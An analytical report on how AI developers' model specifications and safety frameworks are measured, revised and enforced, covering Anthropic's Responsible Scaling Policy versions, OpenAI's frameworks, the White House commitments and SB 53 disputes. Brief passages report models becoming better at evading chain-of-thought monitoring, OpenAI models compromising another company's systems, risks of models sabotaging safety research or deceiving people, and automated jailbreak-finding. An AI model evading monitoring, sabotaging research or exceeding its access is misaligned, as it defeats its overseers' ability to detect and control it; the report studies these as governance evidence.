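GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, o3 80%, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-5 Thinking 89%. The later GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 84% and 87%. With 596 prompts, the 17-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking is much too large to be chance, but the 2-point gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking could easily be. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader and may have favoured answers like its own. Guo and Wolfe graded GPT-4o against rules that OpenAI had partly written after training it, so some of the improvement comes from changes to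 the rules. They left out trick questions, images and agents, and they warn readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously.

### When the rules are unclear

A model can receive a low score because of a flaw in the specification's text. Under one statement in the Model Spec, models should try to prevent imminent harm but offer only generic advice and disclaim expertise. The judges in Ahmed and colleagues' study marked down several models for explaining how to perform CPR in response to a test prompt that described an emergency. Those answers might have saved a life, which was presumably the purpose of the rule.

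Unclear cases can also largely determine a score. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models on more than 300,000 generated scenarios that forced a choice between two values. Violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common in scenarios where the models disagreed strongly.

Compliance scores from different tests are hard to compare because the same model can score lower when more of the prompts are contested. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 2% of clear cases and 18% of contested ones. It would comply 96.4% of the time on a test where a tenth of the prompts are contested, but only 90% of the time if half are.

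Sometimes no answer can comply with every applicable rule in OpenAI's Model Spec. Xie and colleagues used a model to search the spec for conflicting rules of equal rank, then checked the results by hand and confirmed five conflicts. In one, a business wants a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" to feed straight into another program. One rule requires the model to translate without comment, while another requires it to point out the false premise. Whatever the model does, a test that scores each rule separately will record a violation. OpenAI had revised its guidance on false premises in that version of the spec. The company responded positively to the report and began discussing the conflicts internally.

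Five conflicts among 405 rules can't explain failure rates of 11% to 28%, especially since each arises only in unusual situations. Xie and colleagues compared only rules of equal rank, so there may be more conflicts. But a simpler search that didn't make the model justify each conflict produced 221 candidates, of which only three were real. In most of the others, an exception or example elsewhere in the text resolved the apparent conflict. Vague wording and imperfect training are therefore more likely causes of low scores than contradictions. Zhang and colleagues take disagreement between models as a sign of gaps in the text, whereas Xie and colleagues object that it may only reflect how each company trained its models. Both explanations can be right, and a score alone can't distinguish gaps in the text from differences in training.

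Publishing adherence scores could make the specifications worse. Chan warns that developers under pressure to show adherence might write vaguer rules or drop those that are hard for their models to follow.

### Which comes first, the text or the behaviour

The order in which a specification and a model's behaviour change is some evidence of whether the specification shapes the behaviour or describes it. If the developer revises the text after the behaviour has changed, the revision describes that change, but a revision that comes first may have caused it.

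Suppose a developer adds a rule that its model must ask before deleting files. A researcher could write prompts to which the rule applies, then run the same prompts on dated versions of the model from before and after the revision. She would also need prompts for rules that did not change, because newer models tend to do better on everything. If the model improved more on the new rule than on the old ones, and only after the revision, adding the rule might partly explain the improvement.

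A change to the Model Spec can come before a change in behaviour without causing it, because OpenAI writes the spec slightly ahead of its models. For example, OpenAI could decide in March to train for caution, publish the rule in April and release the cautious model in June. The March decision would have caused both the rule and the model's caution. It is therefore only weak evidence that the text directed the behaviour if the text changed first, but fairly strong evidence that it didn't if the behaviour changed first.

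The revision of August 18, 2026, in which OpenAI removed outdated guidance for older models, comes closest to testing whether changes to the text precede or follow changes in behaviour. In March, OpenAI had given an example of such guidance. The Model Spec had advised earlier models to show their work before answering difficult calculations, but current models learned to do so in training without the advice. If the August revision removed that passage, which the release note doesn't specify, it reported a change in behaviour that had happened by March. This is an easy case, however, because advice has to become obsolete before it can be deleted for that reason. A new restriction would better test whether the text can change before behaviour does.

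OpenAI next revised its Model Spec on October 29. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces the company's announcements, the revision reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent, added guidance on memory and personalisation, and dropped most of the detailed rules on style. On the same day, OpenAI made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering. The shared date does not show that the revision caused this change, and the rule against flattery was by then more than twenty months old. The change did not apply to the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro subscriptions, so OpenAI was offering models that differed in how much they flattered users under the same specification.

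OpenAI released GPT-6.2 nineteen days after the revision. It had probably done most of the model's training before the revision, so if GPT-6.2 handles memory or personalisation better than its predecessor, the new guidance more likely described work already under way than prompted it. Outsiders cannot check this because, as Xie and colleagues point out, they do not know which version of the specification was used for each model. OpenAI could fix this by naming the version in each system card.

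Anthropic's constitution shows why the test needs both the date of the internal draft and the date of publication. Anthropic trained Claude on a version of the constitution before publishing it, so a researcher who started from the publication date would find that the behaviour came first and conclude that the text only described it. If she started from the date of the internal draft, she might find that the text had shaped the behaviour. She would still need the publication date to test whether making the text public also affected the model.

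Microsoft's draft could provide a cleaner experiment, because Microsoft published it before training any models on it. Researchers can test the company's current models against the September draft now, then repeat the test shortly before training on the code starts and again afterwards. Any improvement between the first two tests can't come from training on the code, though it could come from staff or critics who had read it. The third test would show how much training added, provided researchers keep using the September draft even if Microsoft later rewrites the code to match its models.

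## What revisions of the policies show

If a framework only informs people, it should change whenever the developer's plans do, with notice and little dispute. A binding framework should change rarely, and the developer is most likely to loosen it, if at all, just before a promise becomes hard to keep.

Loosening a rule just before a release is evidence both that the policy has some force and that it doesn't bind the firm. Suppose Marlow deletes its promise of an outside-tested filter a week before releasing a model without one. If the promise had meant nothing, Marlow could have ignored it and avoided criticism for deleting it, so the text had some force. But Marlow still released the model on the planned day without the filter. Rewriting the promise was easier for Marlow than breaking it or keeping it. Anyone who checked only whether Marlow followed its policy would find full compliance,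 because the release broke no rule in force that day.

### A coding scheme

To compare revisions, a researcher can record the same five facts about each one:

- Direction. A change is looser if it permits something the old text ruled out, tighter if it rules out something the old text permitted, and neutral otherwise. Many revisions do both, so each rule needs its own code.
- Time to the next major release, meaning the first release of a model more capable than any the developer had offered before.
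- Notice. This covers how long before the change took effect the developer published it, and whether it supplied a redline, a copy with every changed word marked.
- The developer's stated reason.
- The reaction, especially from people who had relied on the old text.

Direction takes the most care, because a developer can describe a looser rule as a clarification.

### Anthropic's policy since 2023

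Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023. The table covers the first seven revisions and draws on the company's own change notes.

| Version | In force from | Main changes | Direction | Next major release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; autonomy threshold now triggers only more testing; new threshold for AI research | Mostly looser | New Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7 days later |
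| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | More thresholds for weapons and AI research; no duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed | Claude Opus 4, 52 days later |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Security standard covers fewer insiders | Looser | Claude Opus 4, 8 days later |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Safeguards no longer unconditional; Risk Reports and Roadmap added | Looser on safeguards, tighter on reporting | Claude Mythos Preview, April, selected partners only |
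| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold | Neutral or slightly looser | Claude Mythos Preview, the same month |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust approves outside reviewers | Tighter | Claude Fable 5, 41 days later |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear | Claude Fable 5, 14 days later |

Version 3.4 followed on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes changes to the rules on redactions. Anthropic did not mention these changes when it announced versions 3.1 to 3.3, so they probably came with 3.4.

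Anthropic supplies redlines for version 2.2 and for every version after 3.0, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Readers therefore have word-by-word comparisons mainly for the small revisions. The lack of a redline for 3.0 hardly matters, because Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and a redline would mark almost everything.

Anthropic revised the policy three times in its first 29 months, then five times in the 134 days from February 24, 2026. Faster revision is roughly what one would expect if the policy had become less of a constraint and more of a report. But new rules also need early corrections, and Anthropic made the version 3.1 edits after readers pointed out unclear wording.

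Anthropic published versions 2.0 and 2.2 of its policy within the eight days before a major model release. It was then releasing a major model about every 111 days, so a revision on a random date would have about a 7% chance of falling in that window. The chance that at least two of the three revisions before version 3 would fall there is about 1.5%. This figure overstates the evidence for a connection a little, because the eight-day window was based on the dates themselves, but the revisions were probably connected to the releases.

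Both of these revisions mostly loosened the rules, which is some evidence against an innocent explanation for the connection. Staff preparing a launch have to apply the policy to a real model, and they may find rules that are unclear or don't work. If that explained the revisions, one would expect them to tighten rules about as often as they loosen them.

With version 2.0, Anthropic also admitted four ways in which it had fallen short of version 1. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic responded to the missing techniques by tracking such gaps more closely. In the other three cases it changed the policy. After the late tests, it extended the allowed interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval produced rushed, poorer tests. That is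 plausible, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a three-day lapse, but it mostly changed the policy to match its conduct.

### The security change before Claude Opus 4

Older versions of Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter protections for more dangerous models. The third level, ASL-3, included a security standard for protecting model weights from theft. That standard had never required protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders, meaning very capable employees whom a government had recruited or coerced. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the standard no longer covered any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. On May 22, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

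Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog. The danger at this level was that large numbers of people would get help with weapons from an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats a model's restrictions) than through theft. Few employees could steal the model, so excluding them made little difference to the risk. For the threshold on AI research, the company worried mainly about models sabotaging its work from the inside, which does not require theft.

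The argument about weapons doesn't fully account for the risk that a single employee could steal the weights and post them online, which would give everybody an unguarded model at once. Anthropic can fix a jailbreak after discovering it, but can't fix copies of a model on other people's computers. The company may have thought such a theft very unlikely, but the changelog gives no estimate.

There are two plausible explanations for the revision. Anthropic's security staff may have concluded that the standard had been too broad from the start and corrected it when they first had to apply it. Or the company may have been unable to protect the model against its own skilled employees by May 22 and unwilling to delay the release. The second explanation fits the timing better, because Anthropic had had seven months since version 2.0 to notice that the standard was too broad. Either way, the company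 wanted its practice to match its text on the day of release, or it would not have changed the footnote.

The rest of the standard may well have constrained Anthropic, which says the policy led it to build the classifiers that ASL-3 required. Anthropic put most of the safeguards in place and narrowed one that was probably slow and expensive to complete. The narrowing required only a footnote and drew some criticism.

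### What version 3 removed

Version 2.0 kept Anthropic's original commitment to pause. Under that commitment, the company had to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level even if no competitor did the same.

Version 3.0 ended that obligation. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

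Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both limited to what it calls highly capable models, which could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

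Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless or Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are. That is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which a delay would do the most damage. A third promise, to match a competitor's better safeguard when doing so is no harder for Anthropic, does not require any delay.

Anthropic also stopped listing the exact controls that future models would need. For models that can automate research, it now recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at RAND's SL4, a standard meant to withstand attacks by well-resourced states. Anthropic itself plans to run research projects on extreme security, keep full records of its AI development and report the results. Outsiders can check whether it ran the projects, but the company could carry out its whole plan and still fall short of SL4.

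### What Anthropic promised to report instead

In each Risk Report, Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rival models are just as dangerous. It must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and list notable departures from the safeguards it had previously described. If it justifies going ahead largely because rivals would create the danger anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report. This approval requirement is one of the few rules in version 3.0 that might slow a release, although everyone who applies it is part of Anthropic's own governance.

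Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information readers need to judge its conclusions. Reviewers then get an almost complete copy within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise the company's reasoning and redactions, but they can't stop a release. Version 3.2 strengthened outside review by letting the trust request one and approve the choice of reviewers.

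Anthropic published its first Risk Report, which was more than 100 pages long, in February 2026. METR reviewed the section on automated research twice, once as the report stood on April 27 and once allowing for changes it expected Anthropic to make. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence but recommended larger and better-worded staff surveys. Anthropic was probably changing the report because of METR's comments, and if so, outside review was already improving what readers learned.

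Several duties apply only to highly capable models, a term whose definition refers to doubling the rate of progress. That could mean that AI capabilities improve twice as fast, or that researchers get twice as much done. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the first meaning and said the edit did not significantly change the policy. But this choice postpones the duties compared with the second meaning, because researchers, who would still have to wait for computing power, could become twice as productive well before capabilities improve twice as fast. By November, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which gave the distinction practical importance.

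### Was the old promise ever binding?

The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But the employee added that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

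In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter disputed even this account. The commenter recalled conversations with Anthropic employees who never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did. The commenter accepted that the employees had talked about revising the policy as they learned more, but thought that was very different from making the whole promise conditional.

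The commenter makes the stronger case about how people understood the policy, though the employee is more persuasive about what it allowed. A promise can be unconditional until it is revised, but the right to revise it makes it much less useful to anyone planning around it. The dispute is evidence that some readers had treated the policy as a commitment to act, since people who saw it only as a description of Anthropic's plans would have had little reason to feel misled.

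In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz preferred an open retraction to "silently changing the RSP right before a release". But in a second post he concluded that there were now "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models. He thought that requiring Anthropic to make a good argument would constrain it little if Anthropic also decides which arguments are good.

The timing of version 3.0 is suspicious, though less so than that of 2.2. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research, but that ruling out that it had was getting harder. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. According to Amodei, Anthropic also first got its more powerful Mythos models that month. But the employee who led the rewrite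 had been pushing for it for about a year, so the Mythos models can't have prompted the idea, though they may have made it more urgent.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and the second version on April 15, 2025, a day before it released o3 and o4-mini. In the second version, it removed persuasion from the risks it tracked. Google DeepMind made the opposite change in September 2025, when it published version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which METR lists as covering harmful manipulation. The two developers had access to much the same research but changed their policies on a similar risk in opposite directions. At least one of them must have had reasons other than the evidence, such as a different view of which problems belong in a framework.

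The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework also says that OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

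This clause is narrower than the one in Anthropic's third version. OpenAI can relax a requirement only if it shows that a rival has been careless. Anthropic promises to delay only if it has strong evidence that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful, so the promise doesn't apply when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, which must be most of the time. OpenAI's requirement would still apply in that situation.

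Google DeepMind had made a similar reservation before Anthropic did in 2026. It published its first framework in May 2024 and a second version in February 2025. In the second version, it added recommended security levels for its thresholds, but wrote that some protections benefit society much less unless every relevant developer adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did. By 2026, all three developers had reserved some freedom to do less if their rivals did less.

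Developers may have revised their policies after learning from each other's published ones, which would be an information effect, though not the one Anthropic had hoped for. They could also have responded separately to the same competition. Either way, developers have kept the right to revise. METR found provisions for updating the policy in all twelve published frameworks, but thresholds for dangerous capabilities in only nine.

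The revision that OpenAI announced in August 2026, after its finding about Astra, scores well on notice. Coding its direction would require comparing the rules that applied to Astra with those that replaced them.

### Goals with dates

Anthropic moved its plans for safeguards out of the policy and into its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals with deadlines. The company can change a goal, but it logs the change and gives a reason. It also promises to "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious merely because it could not achieve them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* keeps the original wording of each goal, so readers can compare it with the result.

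| Goal | First deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29; no follow-up goal |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Two under way by April 2 |
| Plan a research environment with extreme security | May 15, 2026 | Deadline moved to September 30, then "broadly achieved" |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | July 1, 2026 | Counted as complete by July 8 |
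| Check that training and models fit the constitution | October 1, 2026 | Partly met; retired October 19 |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside testers do | January 1, 2027 | Completed October 6, 2026 |

The last goal is the clearest success. Anthropic runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find ways around its safeguards. On February 19, 2026, it set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the bounty participants combined, with a focus on chemical and biological weapons. It had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed.

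The company then built an automated system and tested it on eight questions from its bounties, against three generations of the classifiers it uses to block help with biological weapons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had taken weeks or months, and Anthropic finished 87 days early.

Outsiders could judge this goal more easily than most promises in a framework, because it specified a rival method, a deadline and a test. But Anthropic assessed its own work and promised a fuller account later. The results it announced also cover only biological weapons, although the original goal mentioned chemical ones too. Since the company already had a technical approach in mind in February, it might have built the system at about the same time without announcing the goal.

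The less successful goals are better evidence of whether the Roadmap binds Anthropic. Ten days before the plan for a secure research environment was due, the company extended the deadline by four and a half months so that staff could work on broader security improvements. That may have been the safer choice, and readers learned of it at once, but the deadline did not stop the company from changing the order of its work.

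The constitution goal had two problems. Anthropic tested its arguments for its models' safety less thoroughly than it had intended, even though it had expressed high confidence in every part of that work except the part that required looking inside the models. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Anthropic disclosed both problems in the Roadmap's log, which is good evidence that it takes its commitment to disclose seriously.

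Anthropic presented one looser rule as a clarification. It had planned to update the public constitution within 90 days of changing the internal version. As of July 2026, the 90 days start only when it deploys a model trained on the new text, to customers or to its own staff. If training takes four months, the public may have to wait four months longer.

### Calvin's criticism and Amodei's reply

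The dispute over version 3 resumed in October 2026, after someone leaked Anthropic's draft AI safety bill. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, posted a list of nine actions that he thought were hard to reconcile with the company's stated concern for safety. Most were about its growth, its lobbying or its use of AI to speed up research. The fifth was that version 3 had abandoned Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and the sixth was that the company's separate compliance framework was even weaker (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

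Amodei replied on October 21 with nine decisions that he said had lost Anthropic money or market position and made AI safer. They included strict biological safeguards, support for SB 53 and publishing extensive reports on its models. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, reports that he gave the Mythos models as another example. Anthropic had them in February but didn't offer such models to the general public until June, when it had stronger protections against their use in cyberattacks. Amodei thought the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He accepted that Anthropic could have handled some matters on Calvin's list better, but he defended its policy changes because, in Mowshowitz's summary, it needed the flexibility.

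In his November essay, Amodei made a fuller case for relying on openness. He argued that detailed risk analyses help society oversee AI companies, and that responsible practices attract staff, which leads other companies to copy those practices. He tells people who accept a job at Anthropic to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies soon become much more interested in that practice.

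This is an information effect, and Amodei is well placed to have seen it. But staff can choose an employer for its published research or outside evaluators without any assurance about what it will do when a safeguard becomes expensive. Amodei's list shows that Anthropic has sometimes accepted large losses, but Calvin's fifth point was that it no longer promises to do so. Past sacrifices can't replace that promise for people who need to know what the company will do next.

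The Mythos delay in particular is weak evidence that the policy binds Anthropic. None of the four capability thresholds in version 3.0 concerns cyberattacks, so Anthropic made one of its most expensive safety decisions in an area where the policy set no threshold. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November the company decided to pause the general release of new advanced models until safety and security measures caught up. That decision is also weak evidence, because Anthropic had removed its unconditional commitment to pause nine months earlier.

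Amodei wrote in his November essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise depends on what the company believes, whereas the 2023 policy had tied a pause to whether particular safeguards were in place, which outsiders could at least try to check.

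## What compliance and enforcement show

A developer that can easily rewrite its policy has little need to break it, so even a perfect record of compliance would not show that the policy binds. Better evidence would be a case where the policy required something burdensome, the developer did it, and the developer would have acted differently without the policy. The last condition is the hardest to establish.

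An outsider learns less from a kept promise if the firm would probably have kept it without being bound by its policy. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer, Marlow, is bound by its policy. If it is bound, Marlow keeps 95% of its promises. If it isn't, it still keeps 80% of the easy ones, such as publishing test results, because they suit its plans, but only 10% of the hard ones. The outsider's estimate should then rise to only 54% if Marlow keeps an easy promise, but to 90% if it keeps a hard one. If Marlow breaks an easy promise, the estimate should fall to 20%. Most of the evidence about AI developers concerns easy promises, so outsiders learn more from the broken ones than from the kept ones.

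### The White House commitments

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on topics such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores; two people scoring by coin flip would agree on about half. The whole team then settled the disagreements.

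| Company | Indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Adobe, Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53%. (The study prints 37% for Adobe, but its averages add up only if Adobe scored 50%.)

Companies did best on watermarks and other ways of tracing AI-generated images and sound, averaging 92%. Many earned those points automatically because they make no image or audio models. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws averaged 34%, and protection of model weights scored lowest. Wang and colleagues give the average for model weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible. Eleven companies scored zero and the other five each met at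 most two of the three indicators, so the average can't exceed 20.8%.

All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise the models. OpenAI scored highest overall but earned no point for reporting its models' limitations. The companies seem to have kept the promises that suited them, as one would expect if the commitments did little to constrain them.

The scores measure published evidence of compliance, which can differ greatly from actual compliance. A company that kept 80% of its promises but published proof for only two-thirds of those would score 53%, the same as the average. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish such proof, and they have good reasons not to describe how they guard their model weights. A company that scored zero for security may therefore have protections it hasn't disclosed, though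 for each security indicator, at least one company did publish evidence of meeting it.

The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because it has no scores from before 2023. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business practices better than the second's. They recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell what the companies would have done anyway.

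### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI published its compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, 2026. It covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. The framework describes three tiers of capability for each risk except manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory".

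The tiers for weapons and cyberattacks largely match the levels in the voluntary Preparedness Framework. Tier 2 for weapons uses almost the same words as the High threshold in biology, and Tier 3 for cyberattacks describes the abilities that led OpenAI to rate Astra as Critical. Loss of control has no matching level in the voluntary framework, which covers AI that speeds up AI research but not the wider danger of a model evading its developer's control.

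The compliance framework also has a lower threshold for severe risk, counting any risk that a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's voluntary framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But unlike the voluntary framework, which attaches safeguards to its thresholds, the compliance framework attaches none to any particular tier. OpenAI promises "appropriate" protections and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, a judgement it makes itself.

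OpenAI has continued to rate its models under the voluntary framework. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November ratings, in which both models met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released to outside users that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

If any document prompted OpenAI's most expensive safety measures of 2026, it was also the voluntary framework. Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released*, reports that the company stopped work on Astra on August 7, moved it into isolated testing and committed to an outside evaluation. It later added encryption for saved copies of the model and monitoring of sessions in which the model uses tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches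 Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The framework called for these measures, but after the Hugging Face incident OpenAI might have done much the same without one.

### The first allegation: GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. The first accusation came in February 2026, before the compliance framework existed, and concerned the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the coding model as the company's first launch treated as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". The Midas Project says that those safeguards should have included protections against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put these protections in place.

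*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. In its view, the framework required the extra protections only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, and GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

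OpenAI's factual claim is also weakly supported. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. It had treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it reached that level. The same caution would have led the company to assume the model had long-range autonomy too, and to add the protections.

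This dispute shows that a developer can reinterpret an inconvenient rule instead of following, breaking or rewriting it. Reinterpreting can be easier than rewriting because the company doesn't have to announce that it has changed its mind. If it claims that the text always had the meaning it prefers, it also has no change to justify under SB 53. A court could reject that claim, but only after the model had been on sale for months.

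A company can also avoid a rule by finding that its model lacks the ability that triggers it. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who helped design its original policy, said that policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, quotes this remark and adds that Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. A policy that puts that much pressure on the people who apply it must have some force. But if the pressure distorts the company's measurements of its models, the policy also misinforms its readers.

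### The September allegations: missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of three more violations, this time of the new compliance framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not published risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project objected most to the missing assessment of loss of control, because OpenAI's models had compromised another company's systems that summer.

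OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It pointed to its system cards and its voluntary framework, and said the compliance framework explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". This suggests that OpenAI sees the binding compliance framework as a description of work it does under the voluntary one.

The framework does not clearly promise to publish a tier for each model. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and reviews them before it accepts the remaining risk. It also promised to publish details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting" when a model launches. A company could keep both promises without publishing any tiers. OpenAI also could not have published a tier for manipulation, because it had not defined any.

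For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the missing labels matter little, because a reader can tell the tier from the words "High" and "Critical". The complaint about loss of control is much stronger. OpenAI devoted about 50 pages of the GPT-6 Astra system card to alignment and whether people can monitor the model, but the Midas Project found no statement of which tier the model had reached.

That verdict would have shown readers how seriously OpenAI took signs that its models were getting better at evading monitoring. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection, even by people who read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is evading human control. OpenAI had found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what appeared in its chain of thought, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra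 was better still at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

Publishing one would have taken almost no staff time, so the omission is evidence against the view that the framework binds OpenAI, though weaker evidence if the framework never promised publication. A Tier 3 rating might still have hurt OpenAI by making the release look reckless.

SB 53 gives OpenAI little financial reason to worry. If a court found three violations, the fine could reach $3 million. If the court counted each of the three risks with tiers separately for each model, the maximum would be $9 million, or about a thousandth of one percent of the $730 billion valuation that Gallagher gives for the company.

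### When the binding text is not the working one

Anthropic also keeps two documents. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (December 2025) introduced the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would continue to describe what it considered best practice, even where that differed from the law. Gallagher calls the compliance framework much thinner and objects that it defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

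Anthropic wrote that the law ensured companies could not quietly abandon their transparency practices as competition intensified. Two months later, it openly removed its unconditional promise to pause from its voluntary policy. Its description of the law was accurate, since the change was made openly. The law requires companies to keep reporting, but it does not stop them from dropping a promise to pause.

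It is reasonable for a company to keep its voluntary safety policy separate from its compliance framework, because it can then describe goals it may not reach without risking a lawsuit over each one. But readers may assume that the stricter, voluntary policy is legally enforceable. If that policy guides practice while the compliance framework carries the penalties, the regulator can enforce promises that make little difference to how the company works, and the company remains free to change the promises that do affect its work.

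Google's case is less clear. Gallagher's complaint concerns only Google's Frontier Safety Framework, and Google may have a separate document for compliance. In the framework, Google promised to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, it released an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

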